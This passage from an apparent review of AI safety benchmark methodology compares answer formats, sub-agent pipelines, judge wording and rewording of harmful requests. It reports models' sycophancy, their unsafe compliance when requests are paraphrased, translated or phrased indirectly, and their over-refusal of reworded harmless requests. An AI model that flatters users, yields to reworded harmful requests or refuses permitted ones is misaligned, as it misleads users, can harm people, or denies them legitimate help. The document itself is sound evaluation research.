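| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 10 | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU (control) | 50 | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

Percentage points understate changes near 100%. On the normal-curve scale used for the criterion, BBQ scores changed by 1.5 and sycophancy scores by 0.5, both well above the 0.25 for system prompts.

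MMLU scores fell without the options because a list helps a model recognise an answer that it can't recall. Some questions also made little sense without their options, and when Gringras removed 21 problematic ones, the gap shrank to 6 points. On TruthfulQA, listing the options lowers scores because the wrong ones are common misconceptions. But the TruthfulQA gap is 17 answers out of 300, from only 30 questions, so it could be chance.

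### What an open answer allows on BBQ

In 32 of the 60 BBQ items, the passage doesn't contain enough information to answer the question. One item, for example, asks which of two people was reckless when the passage says little about them except their ages. The published figures imply that models answered these items correctly about 76% of the time in multiple choice and 99% in open-ended form. On the other 28 items, where the passage contains the answer, accuracy rose from 91.1% to 99.3%. The 32 items therefore account for about three quarters of the accuracy gap between formats.

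Gringras's explanation is that an open-ended format lets a model answer that the passage doesn't settle the question, while a list of options pushes it to pick someone. This explanation is incomplete, because the multiple-choice version also offers an "unknown" option, which is the correct answer to these items. Even with that option, models declined to name anyone less often when the list included two people than when they answered freely.

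A small follow-up supports this reading. Gringras took ten items that had produced biased multiple-choice answers and asked them again in open form, but told two models they had to choose one of the people. Only 12 of the 20 answers were safe, hardly better than picking one of two people at random. Most of the open format's benefit therefore seems to come from letting models name nobody.

The two formats therefore test somewhat different things. Multiple-choice BBQ tests whether a model resists a stereotype the evaluator offers, while open-ended BBQ tests whether it produces one unprompted. The undecidable items gained 23 points and the others only 8, so the undecidable items may have differential item functioning, but the ceiling exaggerates the difference. On the normal-curve scale, the shifts are about 1.7 and 1.1, and they rest on three and two unsafe open-ended answers, respectively.

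The open format also removed most of the differences between models. In multiple choice, scores ranged from 78.3% for GPT-5.2 to 86.7% for DeepSeek V3.2, a spread of 8.4 points. In open form, every model scored between 97.5% and 100%. The multiple-choice differences may not have been real, however, because the scores of five equally biased models that each answered 120 independent questions would typically span about 8 points by chance. Using the same questions for every model removes some of that noise, but 60 items are too few to rank models this close together in either format.

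### Sycophancy, where the gap depends on the model

Every model gained between 13 and 21 points on BBQ, while gains on the sycophancy test ranged from 2.9 to 32.9 points. The table shows the percentage of answers that resisted the user's view.

| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 60.0 | +2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1 | 75.0 | +32.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1 | 48.6 | +16.4 |
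| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1 | 53.6 | +31.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0 | 29.3 | +14.3 |

GPT-5.2 leads Opus by 15 points in the multiple-choice format and trails it by 15 in the open-ended format. The order of Mistral and DeepSeek also reverses. The 30-point swing between GPT-5.2 and Opus is larger than chance would likely produce with 70 questions, and it isn't a ceiling effect, since all four scores are well below 100%. In the item response equation for prompt formats, this is the $\delta_{jf}$ term, which represents how each model reacts differently to the format. A buyer comparing sycophancy scores from two developers needs to know that both used the same format, and which one.

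The open-ended format also changes what counts as resisting the user's view. Each multiple-choice item has two options, one of which agrees with the user, so a model has to take a side, while in an open answer it can discuss both. Gringras had 20 open answers rechecked after the judge rated them non-sycophantic. Thirteen were clearly independent of the user's view, five were balanced discussions and two were diplomatic hedges. If those proportions held for all the answers rated non-sycophantic, counting only the clearly independent ones would lower the open-ended rate from 53.3% to about 35%, almost the same as the multiple-choice rate. Twenty answers are too few to be sure, but the largest gap in the study may depend mostly on whether a balanced answer counts as resistance. The same difficulty arose in the system prompt study over whether to count a clarifying question as a refusal.

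### Whether the open-ended scoring was simply more lenient

The gaps could also be due to the judge being more lenient than the answer key. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a shorter account of the same study, Gringras responds that a lenient judge would have raised the scores on both controls, and neither score rose.

This rules out a judge that passes nearly everything, but it rules out little else. The control on AI facts appears to have only ten questions. MMLU is harder without its answer options, so its scores could fall even if the judge were somewhat lenient. Deciding whether a reply is biased also leaves a judge more room for leniency than comparing an answer with a known fact.

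Gringras ran 18 checks on the scoring and the software; 15 passed and three passed in part. In one check, an auditor reread 30 open BBQ answers that the judge had marked safe and agreed with the judge on all 30. Gringras calls this an expert manual audit in the main text but identifies the auditor in an appendix as Claude Opus 4.6, which had written six of the answers. Another check classified all 600 open BBQ answers and found no generic evasions. About 53% of the answers hedged, and hedging is correct for about the same share of items.

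The largest check used GPT-5.2 to regrade 200 responses, 50 from each of four benchmarks. GPT-5.2 agreed with the original label 91% of the time and was stricter by 4 points overall. Stricter grading would lower the open-ended scores, which are the higher of the two, and narrow the gap between formats. Gringras argues instead that the stricter regrading makes the format finding conservative, which is incorrect. The correction would be at most about 2 points for BBQ and TruthfulQA, where the judges disagreed on one response in 50, and at most 10 for sycophancy, where they disagreed on five. The BBQ and sycophancy gaps would remain after corrections of this size.

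It is unclear, though, how well this check covers the open BBQ answers. The reported agreement (a kappa of 0.93) is possible only if eight or nine of the 50 regraded BBQ responses were unsafe. In the matched pairs, the judge marked only five of 600 open BBQ answers unsafe, so at least some of the regraded responses must have come from outside those 600. Having people grade a sample of the open answers would be a better test.

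Multiple-choice scoring can also introduce errors. In a related experiment, Llama 4 often reasoned at length before answering, and the scoring program took the first answer it found. Taking the last answer instead raised Llama's measured BBQ accuracy from 76.7% to 93.0%, a change as large as the whole BBQ format gap. For the matched pairs, Gringras rechecked 30 multiple-choice answers and found no such errors.

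### Splitting a task among sub-agents

The matched pairs came from a larger experiment on the software that surrounds a model when it works as an agent. Six models gave 62,808 responses, either directly or through one of three pipelines. One pipeline added reasoning steps and another added a critic, and each changed the pooled safety rate by less than a percentage point. In the third, called map-reduce, the model broke a question into parts, answered each part in a separate call and combined the results. This lowered the rate from 72.8% to 65.5%, which made it look as though delegating work to sub-agents weakened a model's safety training.

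Gringras then traced 1,285 of the calls to see what the sub-agents had received. Nearly all of the sub-agents received the safety instructions, but at most 4% received the answer options. They were therefore answering open-ended questions, and the last step had to convert their findings back into an answer letter.

Gringras reran TruthfulQA and BBQ questions, this time giving every sub-agent the answer options, to test whether the missing options had caused the loss. The table gives the percentage of safe answers.

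| Model | Direct | Split | Split, options kept | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 75.0 | 87.5 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.2 | 67.7 | 73.5 | 40% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 79.5 | 61.5 | 74.5 | 73% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3 | 45.9 | 65.5 | 64% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.3 | 69.3 | 66.0 | not calculated |

Giving the sub-agents the multiple-choice options recovered between 40% and 89% of the drop in score for four models. Gringras left Llama out of that range because its initial drop was small, but its score fell further when the sub-agents had the options.

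Gringras concludes that most of the apparent harm came from a change of format and that the rest, between 11% and 60% depending on the model, came from splitting the task. The rerun shows that sub-agents do better on multiple-choice questions when they can see the choices. It doesn't show that the original loss was only a measurement artefact, because a real pipeline that drops part of a user's question will also give worse answers. A move to open-ended questions can't explain the loss by itself either, since open-ended questions received higher scores in the matched pairs. The loss seems to come from asking an open question in the middle of a task and then requiring a letter at the end.

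Gringras also reports that, in the matched pairs, splitting the task usually changed scores within each format by less than 2 points. This is hard to reconcile with the larger experiment, where splitting lowered multiple-choice TruthfulQA scores from 83.1% to 63.6%, unless the second pipeline passed along the answer options. Sets of 10 to 70 questions are also too small to show that two conditions differ by less than 2 points.

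For sycophancy, splitting the task raised average resistance to the user's view by 2.5 points, but the effect differed widely between models. Opus's resistance fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. Part of the reason may be what the models copied into their sub-questions. Models resisted the user's view 24.5% of the time when their sub-questions included the user's political leaning, values or opinions, compared with 35.5% when they didn't. DeepSeek and Opus, the only two models whose resistance fell, copied such details most often, in 58% and 50% of their items.

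### Generalizability theory and a coefficient of zero

Generalizability theory estimates how well scores obtained under one set of conditions would hold up under others. It divides the variance in scores into components. For models tested in several formats, the two that matter are the variance between the models' long-run averages, $\sigma^2_m$, and the variance from the interaction between model and format, $\sigma^2_{mf}$. If each model's score is an average over $n$ formats, the generalizability coefficient is

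$$G=\frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m+\sigma^2_{mf}/n}.$$

A $G$ of 1 means the models would keep the same relative positions in any other formats of the same kind, and 0 means the observed differences between them don't predict how they would differ in other formats. A format that raises every model's score equally doesn't lower $G$, because the differences between models stay the same.

For example, the ten scores in the sycophancy table give estimates of about 198 for $\sigma^2_m$ and 79 for $\sigma^2_{mf}$, in squared percentage points. With one format, $G$ is $198/(198+79)$, or 0.71, and averaging the two formats raises it to 0.83. So the formats agree on a good deal, such as Llama's low position, even though the leading model changes. The same calculation for BBQ gives only 0.23 with one format, because the models hardly differ. But with only five models these estimates are imprecise, and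 a standard 95% interval for the sycophancy figure of 0.71 runs from 0 to about 0.97.

Gringras's own analysis generalizes over benchmarks and pipelines, not over answer formats. It used the safety rates of six models on four benchmarks in four configurations, and estimated $G$ at 0.000, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.752. The estimate of $\sigma^2_m$ was slightly negative. This can happen when the models' averages differ less than we would expect from the interactions alone, and analysts usually then set the variance to zero. The interaction between model and benchmark made up 71% of the variance. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, ranked second on BBQ and last on sycophancy.

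Gringras concludes from this that no consistent dimension of overall safety exists and that adding benchmarks wouldn't help. The interval is too wide to support the first conclusion, since a coefficient of 0.75 would make an average over the four benchmarks fairly dependable. The second follows from setting $\sigma^2_m$ to zero, because the formula then gives zero for any number of benchmarks. The interval also understates the uncertainty, because it comes from resampling the six models and doesn't account for having only four benchmarks.

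A low coefficient wouldn't be surprising, because the benchmarks measure different traits, namely sycophancy, social bias, truthfulness and over-refusal. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* had already found truthfulness and refusal strictness almost unrelated. A company that cares only about these four benchmarks would also have no reason to count the differences between them as error. The result is a fair warning against using a single safety score, but it isn't evidence for or against BBQ measuring the same construct in its two formats.

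### Twenty-two layouts of BBQ

Prompt layout matters even when the question stays the same. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on BBQ questions using 22 prompt constructions. These combined 11 ways of presenting the options, including letters, numbers, bullets and no list, with two orders of reply, answer first or reasoning first. They ran each combination five times.

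Within each combination of model and bias category, prompt construction explained a median of 55% of the variance in scores for passages that settle the question and 61% for passages that don't. The rest is random variation between identical runs, so these figures can't show whether prompt construction matters more than the choice of model. With 22 constructions and five runs of each, chance alone would produce about 19%, so that is the baseline rather than zero.

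The size of the changes is more informative. BBQ's bias score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. GLM 4.7 Flash scored 0.122 for physical appearance bias under one construction and −0.002 under another. Tang and colleagues report this as a 57-fold difference with a reversal of direction, but −0.002 is practically no bias, and dividing by a number that close to zero can give almost any ratio. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a stronger example. Its score for age bias on undecidable passages ranged from 0.19 to 0.39, so one layout made it look about twice as biased as another. For Sonnet and GPT-5.5, the two frontier models in the study, the most and least biased scores in a category never had opposite signs.

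The models' rankings changed a great deal in the four categories that Tang and colleagues chose to display. In the category for sexual orientation in undecidable passages, 12 of the 13 models always scored within 0.054 of zero, so tiny changes were enough to reorder them.

Tang and colleagues propose replacing such tests with a measure of how models change their positions in conversation when they or their partners have a stated race, age or gender. They collected 8 million conversations and found that some patterns recurred across three benchmarks. All the conversations used the same prompt construction, which listed no options and put the reasoning first. The new measure may be more stable than BBQ scores, but the study didn't test that.

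### Scoring the label or the text of an answer

An evaluator who uses multiple choice can ask which label (A, B, C or D) the model finds most probable, or which full answer text. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, compared the two with a latent-space item response model. It gives the chance that model $m$ answers item $i$ correctly as

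$$P(Y_{mi}=1)=\sigma\big(\theta_m+\beta_i-\lVert z_m-w_i\rVert\big),$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's overall performance and $\beta_i$ is the easiness of the item. The last term is the distance between the model's position $z_m$ and the item's position $w_i$ on a two-dimensional map. A model does better on items that are close to it, so two models with the same $\theta$ can succeed on different items, which a one-trait model doesn't allow.

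The data come from capability benchmarks, not safety tests, but they show what can go wrong with fixed answers. One set, Web of Lies, has 122 questions whose answer is "Yes" and 128 whose answer is "No". One language model got every "Yes" question right and every "No" question wrong, and another did the reverse. They scored 49% and 51%, and probably neither score measured reasoning. The "Yes" and "No" items formed separate clusters on the map.

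Luo and colleagues then tested 18 models on 2,399 questions from four benchmarks. They kept the prompt identical and changed only whether they scored each answer's label or its text. Scoring the label made items with the same correct answer cluster more strongly, by 0.06 to 0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete clustering. Printing the labels while still scoring the text had little effect. A preference for particular letters may not be the only cause, because labels are much shorter than answer texts, which affects their probabilities.

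A similar pattern could distort the two-option sycophancy test. A model that favours the letter A would seem to agree with users whenever A is the agreeing option, so the evaluator should label that option A in half of the items and B in the rest.

Evaluators who want to know how models rank on the answer text need to score the text itself, because correcting label-based scores afterwards is less reliable. Luo and colleagues estimated how much better or worse each model did when a particular label was correct, and removed that effect from its label-based score. If this correction could replace scoring the text, it should have made the label-based and text-based rankings more alike, but for 17 of the models the correlation between them fell from 0.98 to 0.88.

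## Rewording the harmful request and rewording the judge's instructions

Surface wording is the last of the four parts of a prompt format. Most benchmarks give each harmful request in a single English phrasing, although many others were possible. The wording of the judge's instructions is also arbitrary. Two 2026 studies each varied one of these wordings and kept the rest of the test the same.

### Five forms of 370 requests

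Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, took 370 requests about physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and violence from HarmBench and AdvBench. They tested each request in its standard form and in four other versions with the same intent: a paraphrase, a translation, a mixture of two languages and an indirect phrasing. All five models received identical text. Some earlier studies had asked the tested model to do the rewording itself, which confuses its skill at rewording with its safety. A Claude model judged whether each reply gave usable harmful content.

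Averaged over the five models, the unsafe rate was 12.4% in the standard form and between 7.9% and 12.5% in the reworded forms, so rewording made little difference or lowered the rate slightly. Rates for individual models changed more. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell from 18.9% to 6.8% with indirect phrasing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 14.9% to 6.5% with mixed languages.

The researchers tested each change with McNemar's test, which compares the same items under two conditions. It excludes requests that had the same result both times and checks whether the rest split evenly between the two directions of change. When GPT-4o-mini received the translations, 24 requests went from safe to unsafe and 2 went from unsafe to safe. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 95,000 tries.

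Zhou and colleagues ran 20 such tests, one for each combination of five models and four new forms, and applied a correction that makes each test stricter. Six results remained significant, and only GPT-4o-mini's was an increase in unsafe replies. No form was the most dangerous for every model. But in the typical test, only 26 requests changed result, and the true split between the two directions had to be about 20 to 6 for an 80% chance of detection, so the other 14 tests could easily have missed real effects.

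### Equal rates with different failures

A model can have the same refusal rate in two formats and still fail on different requests. In this constructed example, R is a refusal and C is compliance with a harmful request.

| Request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard form | R | R | R | R | R | R | R | R | C | C | 80% |
| Reworded | R | R | R | R | R | R | C | C | R | R | 80% |

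Let $b$ be the number of requests that become unsafe after rewording, $c$ the number that become safe, and $n$ the total. The unsafe rate changes by $(b-c)/n$, which is zero here because $b$ and $c$ are both 2. McNemar's test also compares $b$ with $c$, so it detects no difference either. The share of requests that are unsafe in at least one form (the union) is higher than the standard rate by $b/n$. In this example it is 40%, twice the rate in either form.

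The next table gives the percentage of unsafe results in Zhou and colleagues' data. "Newly unsafe" requests had a safe result in the standard form and an unsafe result in at least one other form.

| Model | Standard form | Worst single form | Union of five forms | Newly unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 | 5.4 |
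| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 6.2 |

The share of requests that failed in at least one form exceeds the failure rate of the worst single form by 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the standard form was the worst of the five, yet only about half of the requests that failed in at least one form failed in that one. The last column gives percentages of all 370 requests. As percentages of the requests that were safe in the standard form, the figures range from about 6% to 15%.

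The worst single form and the union are both worst-case scores. The worst single form estimates how often a model would fail if everyone wrote in that form, while the union is closer to the risk from a person who tries several phrasings of one request. Neither score assumes that the forms measure a single trait, but a claim that rewording lowered the model's tendency to refuse depends on that assumption.

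These changes also aren't necessarily DIF, which would appear across models generally, as it did for the mistranslated items in MultiJail. A request that fails in translation only for Gemini 2.5 Pro reflects something specific to that model. The published rates don't show how often the same request changed in several models, and five models would be too few to estimate a shift for each request anyway.

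### More forms and more failures

One objection is that adding a form can never shrink the union of failures. If a model failed at random, five tries would find more failures than one, even if the wording had no effect.

Zhou and colleagues reply that five independent tries at the observed rates would give unions of 26% to 58%, above the actual 12% to 28%. This gap only shows that some requests are riskier than others in every form. If each request had its own fixed chance of failure, whatever its wording, the union would also fall below the figure for independent tries, but it would still grow with each added form.

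Their noise-floor test is better evidence that repeated tries alone can't explain the increase. They sent the standard form of every request five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 at temperature 0, the setting that minimises randomness. The wording of DeepSeek's replies differed in 98% of the repeats, but no request changed from safe to unsafe in either model (95% interval 0% to 1%). New forms changed 9.2% and 6.2% of requests from safe to unsafe in the two models.

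That zero may not hold for other models. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Over five runs at temperature 0, the label changed at least once for between 5% and 12% of the requests, about the same share as changed with wording in Zhou and colleagues' study. Larsen used three labels (refuse, partial and comply), which leaves more room for changes, and the judge sometimes labeled identical replies differently. For Qwen 2.5, it gave mixed labels to 9 of 154 requests whose five replies were identical. Larsen also included requests for copyrighted text, by far the least stable category, which Zhou and colleagues left out.

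Gemini 2.5 Pro has the largest gap and no measured noise floor. With translated requests, its refusals fell from 71% to 59% and its unsafe replies also fell, from 15% to 8%, so the share that were neither rose from about 14% to 34%. Zhou and colleagues cut every reply off at 256 tokens, and some of these replies may have ended before they reached anything usable. Part of Gemini's sensitivity to wording could therefore come from the length limit.

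*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that judge errors add up when a request counts as failed if the judge flags any reply to it. They also add up in a union across forms. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe replies at random, four extra forms would produce false alarms on about 4% of requests. The noise floor is evidence against random errors of that size, because the judge labelled differently worded replies consistently. But it can't detect errors that occur only in one form, such as misreading replies in another language.

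Even if every failure is real, the number of failures in the union depends on how many forms the evaluator tried. On average, one of the five forms elicited 53% of the failures in the union, and three elicited 85%. All five elicited 100% by definition, so adding a sixth form could lower the other percentages but not raise them. Two models' unions are comparable only if both models received the same forms.

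*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) reports a similar contrast for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Both refused more than 94% of reworded prompts, but failed to refuse at least one version of about a third of the original requests. This share depends on the number of versions, since seven independent tries with a 6% failure rate would give a 35% chance of at least one failure.

### Whether the intent survived

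A reworded request might get a safer reply because it is no longer harmful. To check this, Zhou and colleagues had the judge compare each new version with the original. It rated the intent as preserved in 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions, but in only 82% of the indirect ones. Some of the indirect versions had turned into abstract questions, which partly explains their low rate of unsafe replies.

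Leaving out the versions that had lost the original intent lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's union from 27.8% to 25.9% and didn't change GPT-4o-mini's or DeepSeek-V3's. Loss of intent therefore explains little of the union. However, the same model judged both intent and safety, so if it misread a request, that could affect both ratings. It would be better to have people check the intent, as native speakers did for some of the MultiJail translations.

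The forms are also less varied than they seem, because the researchers made three of the four with the same machine translation tool. The indirect phrasing, which they made differently, was enough on its own to make 1.1% to 4.6% of requests newly unsafe in the three models with published figures. So the shared tool doesn't explain the whole effect, but five unrelated forms might have given a larger union.

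### The same instability on harmless requests

Zhou and colleagues also reworded 250 harmless requests from XSTest. Depending on the model, 6% to 18% were answered in the standard form but refused in another, while 5% to 13% of harmful requests drew unsafe responses only after rewording. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, the change was larger on harmless requests, at 14% and 18%.

Rewording therefore doesn't simply weaken a model's safety training. If it made the model uniformly more or less ready to refuse, one kind of error would increase and the other would decrease, though opposite shifts for different wordings could increase both. The comparison is rough, because the harmless requests cover different topics from the harmful ones and have no noise floor of their own. Matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, reworded in the same way, would make it more reliable.

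The five models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect safety scores only because their providers' filters blocked every request before it reached the model. Rewording those requests would therefore test the filters rather than the models.

Some evidence suggests that recent models are steadier on other tasks. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, distinguish two kinds of reliability from psychometrics: test-retest reliability (agreement between repeated runs) and parallel-forms reliability (agreement between versions of a test). They used 68 variants of a prompt to ask four models to choose between a gamble worth 10 tokens on average and a sure amount. The sure amount that a model treated as equal to the gamble barely moved for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash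 and Grok 4.6, but moved by about 0.9 tokens for Claude Opus 5. (The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but its figures show that it was the least stable.) However, a model can calculate the value of a gamble, so steadiness on this task is little evidence of steadiness on borderline requests, where the model has to decide what counts as harmful.

### Twelve wordings of the judge's instructions

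*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) kept the requests and replies fixed and reworded only the judge's instructions. Six models each answered HarmBench's 400 requests once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the replies under 12 sets of instructions. All 12 used the same definition of harm. Half asked the judge to assess each reply claim by claim, and the other half asked for an overall verdict. Within each half, half of the sets told the judge it was an expert. Zhang wrote three wordings, meant to be equivalent, for each of the four combinations. The table gives the percentage of DeepSeek V3's replies that the judge called harmful.

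| Instructions | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, expert | 15.3 | 13.3 | 33.3 |
| Claim by claim, neutral | 21.1 | 17.8 | 35.1 |
| Overall verdict, expert | 29.0 | 23.0 | 37.4 |
| Overall verdict, neutral | 31.8 | 20.3 | 37.5 |

The judge rated 13.3% of the replies harmful under one set of instructions and 37.5% of the same replies harmful under another. Most of this range appears within the first row, where only the surface wording differs. About 79% of the variance among the 12 rates lies within rows, compared with the roughly 73% expected if the type of instruction had no effect. The deliberate changes in method therefore made no clear difference beyond the rewording.

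DeepSeek ranked as the least safe model under all 12 wordings, but some models with similar harmful rates changed order. GLM-5 usually had a higher harmful rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was judging its own replies. GPT-4.1's rate stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%.

Most of the instability came from copyright requests. Their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across the 12 wordings, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they could account for up to 9.9 of the 11.9 points by which the average rate over the six models moved. Zhang suggests that replies to these requests are open to interpretation, for example when a model paraphrases a protected text instead of reproducing it. Scoring copyright separately would remove most of this instability.

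Without human labels, Zhang's data can't show which wording was most accurate. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, compared judges with human labels. Adding worked examples to the instructions did not always improve a judge's agreement with people, but it did move the judge's own threshold, which signal detection theory calls its criterion. One judge, Fanar, missed 14 to 20 violations for every false alarm without examples and about five with them.

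### How judge errors imitate DIF

If an evaluator compares two system prompts but grades the replies under each with a different one of Zhang's wordings of the judge's instructions, scores on the copyright requests could shift by 40 points while scores on the other requests hardly change. A DIF test would then flag the copyright requests even if the replies were identical under both system prompts.

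Using the same judge instructions for every format prevents this, but the judge may still make more mistakes in one format because the replies look different. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Know Thy Judge* with 100 replies, half of them harmful. A language model rewrote the replies in other styles, and a human annotator labelled them almost exactly as before. HarmBench's own judge missed 12% of the harmful replies in the original style and 36% in a storytelling style, while Llama Guard 3 missed no more in the storytelling style than in the original. A system prompt that gives a model a storytelling persona could therefore make the model look safer to some judges but not to others.

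*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compares two real prompt conditions. A judge and a person both labelled 855 pairs of replies from an agent. In each pair, the agent's prompt included stored memories for one reply but not for the other.

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to the judge | 114 (13.3%) | 287 (33.6%) |
| Unsafe according to the person | 83 (9.7%) | 177 (20.7%) |
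| Safe replies that the judge wrongly flagged | 35 of 772 (4.5%) | 112 of 678 (16.5%) |

Memory did make the agent less safe, but judge errors accounted for nearly half of the apparent effect. Safety fell by 11.0 points according to the person and 20.2 points according to the judge's labels.

The general relation is

$$p = u\,q_1 + (1-u)(1-q_0),$$

where $p$ is the rate of replies judged unsafe, $u$ is the true unsafe rate, $q_1$ is the share of unsafe replies that the judge flags (its sensitivity) and $q_0$ is the share of safe replies that it passes (its specificity). If a format changes $q_1$ or $q_0$, then $p$ changes even when $u$ doesn't.

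Such errors can look like DIF even if they affect all requests equally. If two requests have true unsafe rates of 5% and 50% in both conditions, applying the memory study's error rates raises the judged rate from 9% to 21% for the first and from 50% to 58% for the second. On the log-odds scale that item response models use, the first shift is about three times as large as the second. A researcher using a DIF test would conclude that the new format especially affected requests that models normally handle safely.

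A judge's errors can also depend on the topic. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language-model judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better with explicit harms such as violence. If a new format makes financial replies longer or more technical, the judge's errors might increase on those requests alone. This would look just like a change in how the tested models handle financial requests.

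### A human-labelled sample from each format

An evaluator can check whether the judge caused a difference between formats by having people label a sample of replies from each format without seeing the judge's labels. Comparing $q_1$ and $q_0$ between formats shows whether the judge's errors depend on the format. For requests that a DIF test has flagged, people can label all the replies and the evaluator can repeat the test on those labels. If the difference disappears, the judge caused it.

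Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a statistical model from educational testing that includes the rater. In their study, language models rated social media comments for hate speech by answering ten questions about each one. The log-odds of rater $j$ choosing answer $k$ over the next milder answer are

$$h_n-d_i-s_j-t_k,$$

where $h_n$ is the hatefulness of comment $n$, $d_i$ is the difficulty of question $i$, $s_j$ is the rater's severity (here, its reluctance to call something hateful) and $t_k$ is the threshold for that answer. A change in $s_j$ between conditions is called differential rater functioning, the counterpart of DIF for raters. Reversing the order of the questions raised severity significantly in four of nine models. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful answer fell by nearly half.

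The researchers could measure this because they fixed $h_n$ and $d_i$ at values estimated from human ratings. Without such an anchor, a more lenient judge and less harmful replies would produce the same data. Using several language-model judges doesn't solve the problem if they make the same mistakes, so human labels play the role here that anchor items play in a DIF test.

Human labels also allow a correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends solving the equation above for the true rate:

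$$\hat u=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

Correcting a judged rate requires the judge's error rates for the same prompt format. In the memory study, the judged rate with memory was 33.6%, while the person who labelled the replies found 20.7%. Correcting the judged rate with error rates from replies without memory lowers it only to 32.0%. Using error rates from replies with memory gives 20.7%, but this match is guaranteed because those error rates come from the same labelled replies.

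Correcting a judge's labels with the same error rates for both models can make a comparison worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions where one was 4.8 points more accurate. One judge's raw labels put the more accurate model 12.7 points behind, and the shared-rate correction put it 33.0 points behind. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but gave an interval more than 100 points wide, because the judge could barely tell the more accurate model's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler recommends reporting $q_0+q_1-1$ for each model, along with the difference between models. An evaluator could do the same for each prompt format.

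An evaluator would need to label about 100 safe replies from each format to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false alarms from 4.5% to 16.5%, and as many again for each type of request checked separately. Estimating sensitivity is harder because unsafe replies are rare. If 5% of replies are unsafe, a random sample of 100 contains about five. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had this problem in a study of film and product recommendations, where one of the two error rates for the film catalogue was based on only three labels, and three of the four corrected film rates came out below zero. Sampling more of the replies that the judge flagged would supply more unsafe examples, but the evaluator must then weight the sample to match the full set and still label enough unflagged replies to find the harmful ones that the judge missed.

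## When a safety comparison across models or formats is meaningful

Researchers have varied almost every part of a safety test to see how the scores change, but few have checked whether the items still measured the same thing.

| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed | What happened to the models | Invariance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* | System prompt | Requests | All 13 moved the same way | None |
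| Weidener and colleagues | System prompt, including a very strict one | Requests | One of five rose from near the bottom to second place | None |
| Guo and colleagues | Chat template | Requests | Order changed | None |
| Gringras | Answer format | Questions | Order changed on sycophancy | None |
| Zhou and colleagues | Wording of the request | Intent | Averages barely moved, single models moved more | None |
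| Zhang | Wording of the judge's instructions | Requests and replies | Levels moved, and similar models changed places | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Language | Intent | Some were safer outside English, others less safe | DIF by language |
| Stewart and colleagues | Developer | Requests and format | Developers differed on single items | Number of traits, DIF by developer |

Only the last two studies tested how individual items worked, and they compared languages and developers. The others show how much scores change with the prompt or the judge, but not how much of that change comes from the models and how much from the items.

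Models that were far apart in safety mostly kept their order when the judge instructions were reworded. In Zhang's study, the rankings under different wordings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.89, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Zhang also resampled the requests 1,000 times to test how stable the order of each pair of models was. No model changed places with DeepSeek V3, the least safe, in more than 1% of the samples. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed places between at least two wordings in 84%. MiniMax M2, the safest model, changed places with GPT-4.1 in 52%, although Zhang describes it as being as stable as DeepSeek V3.

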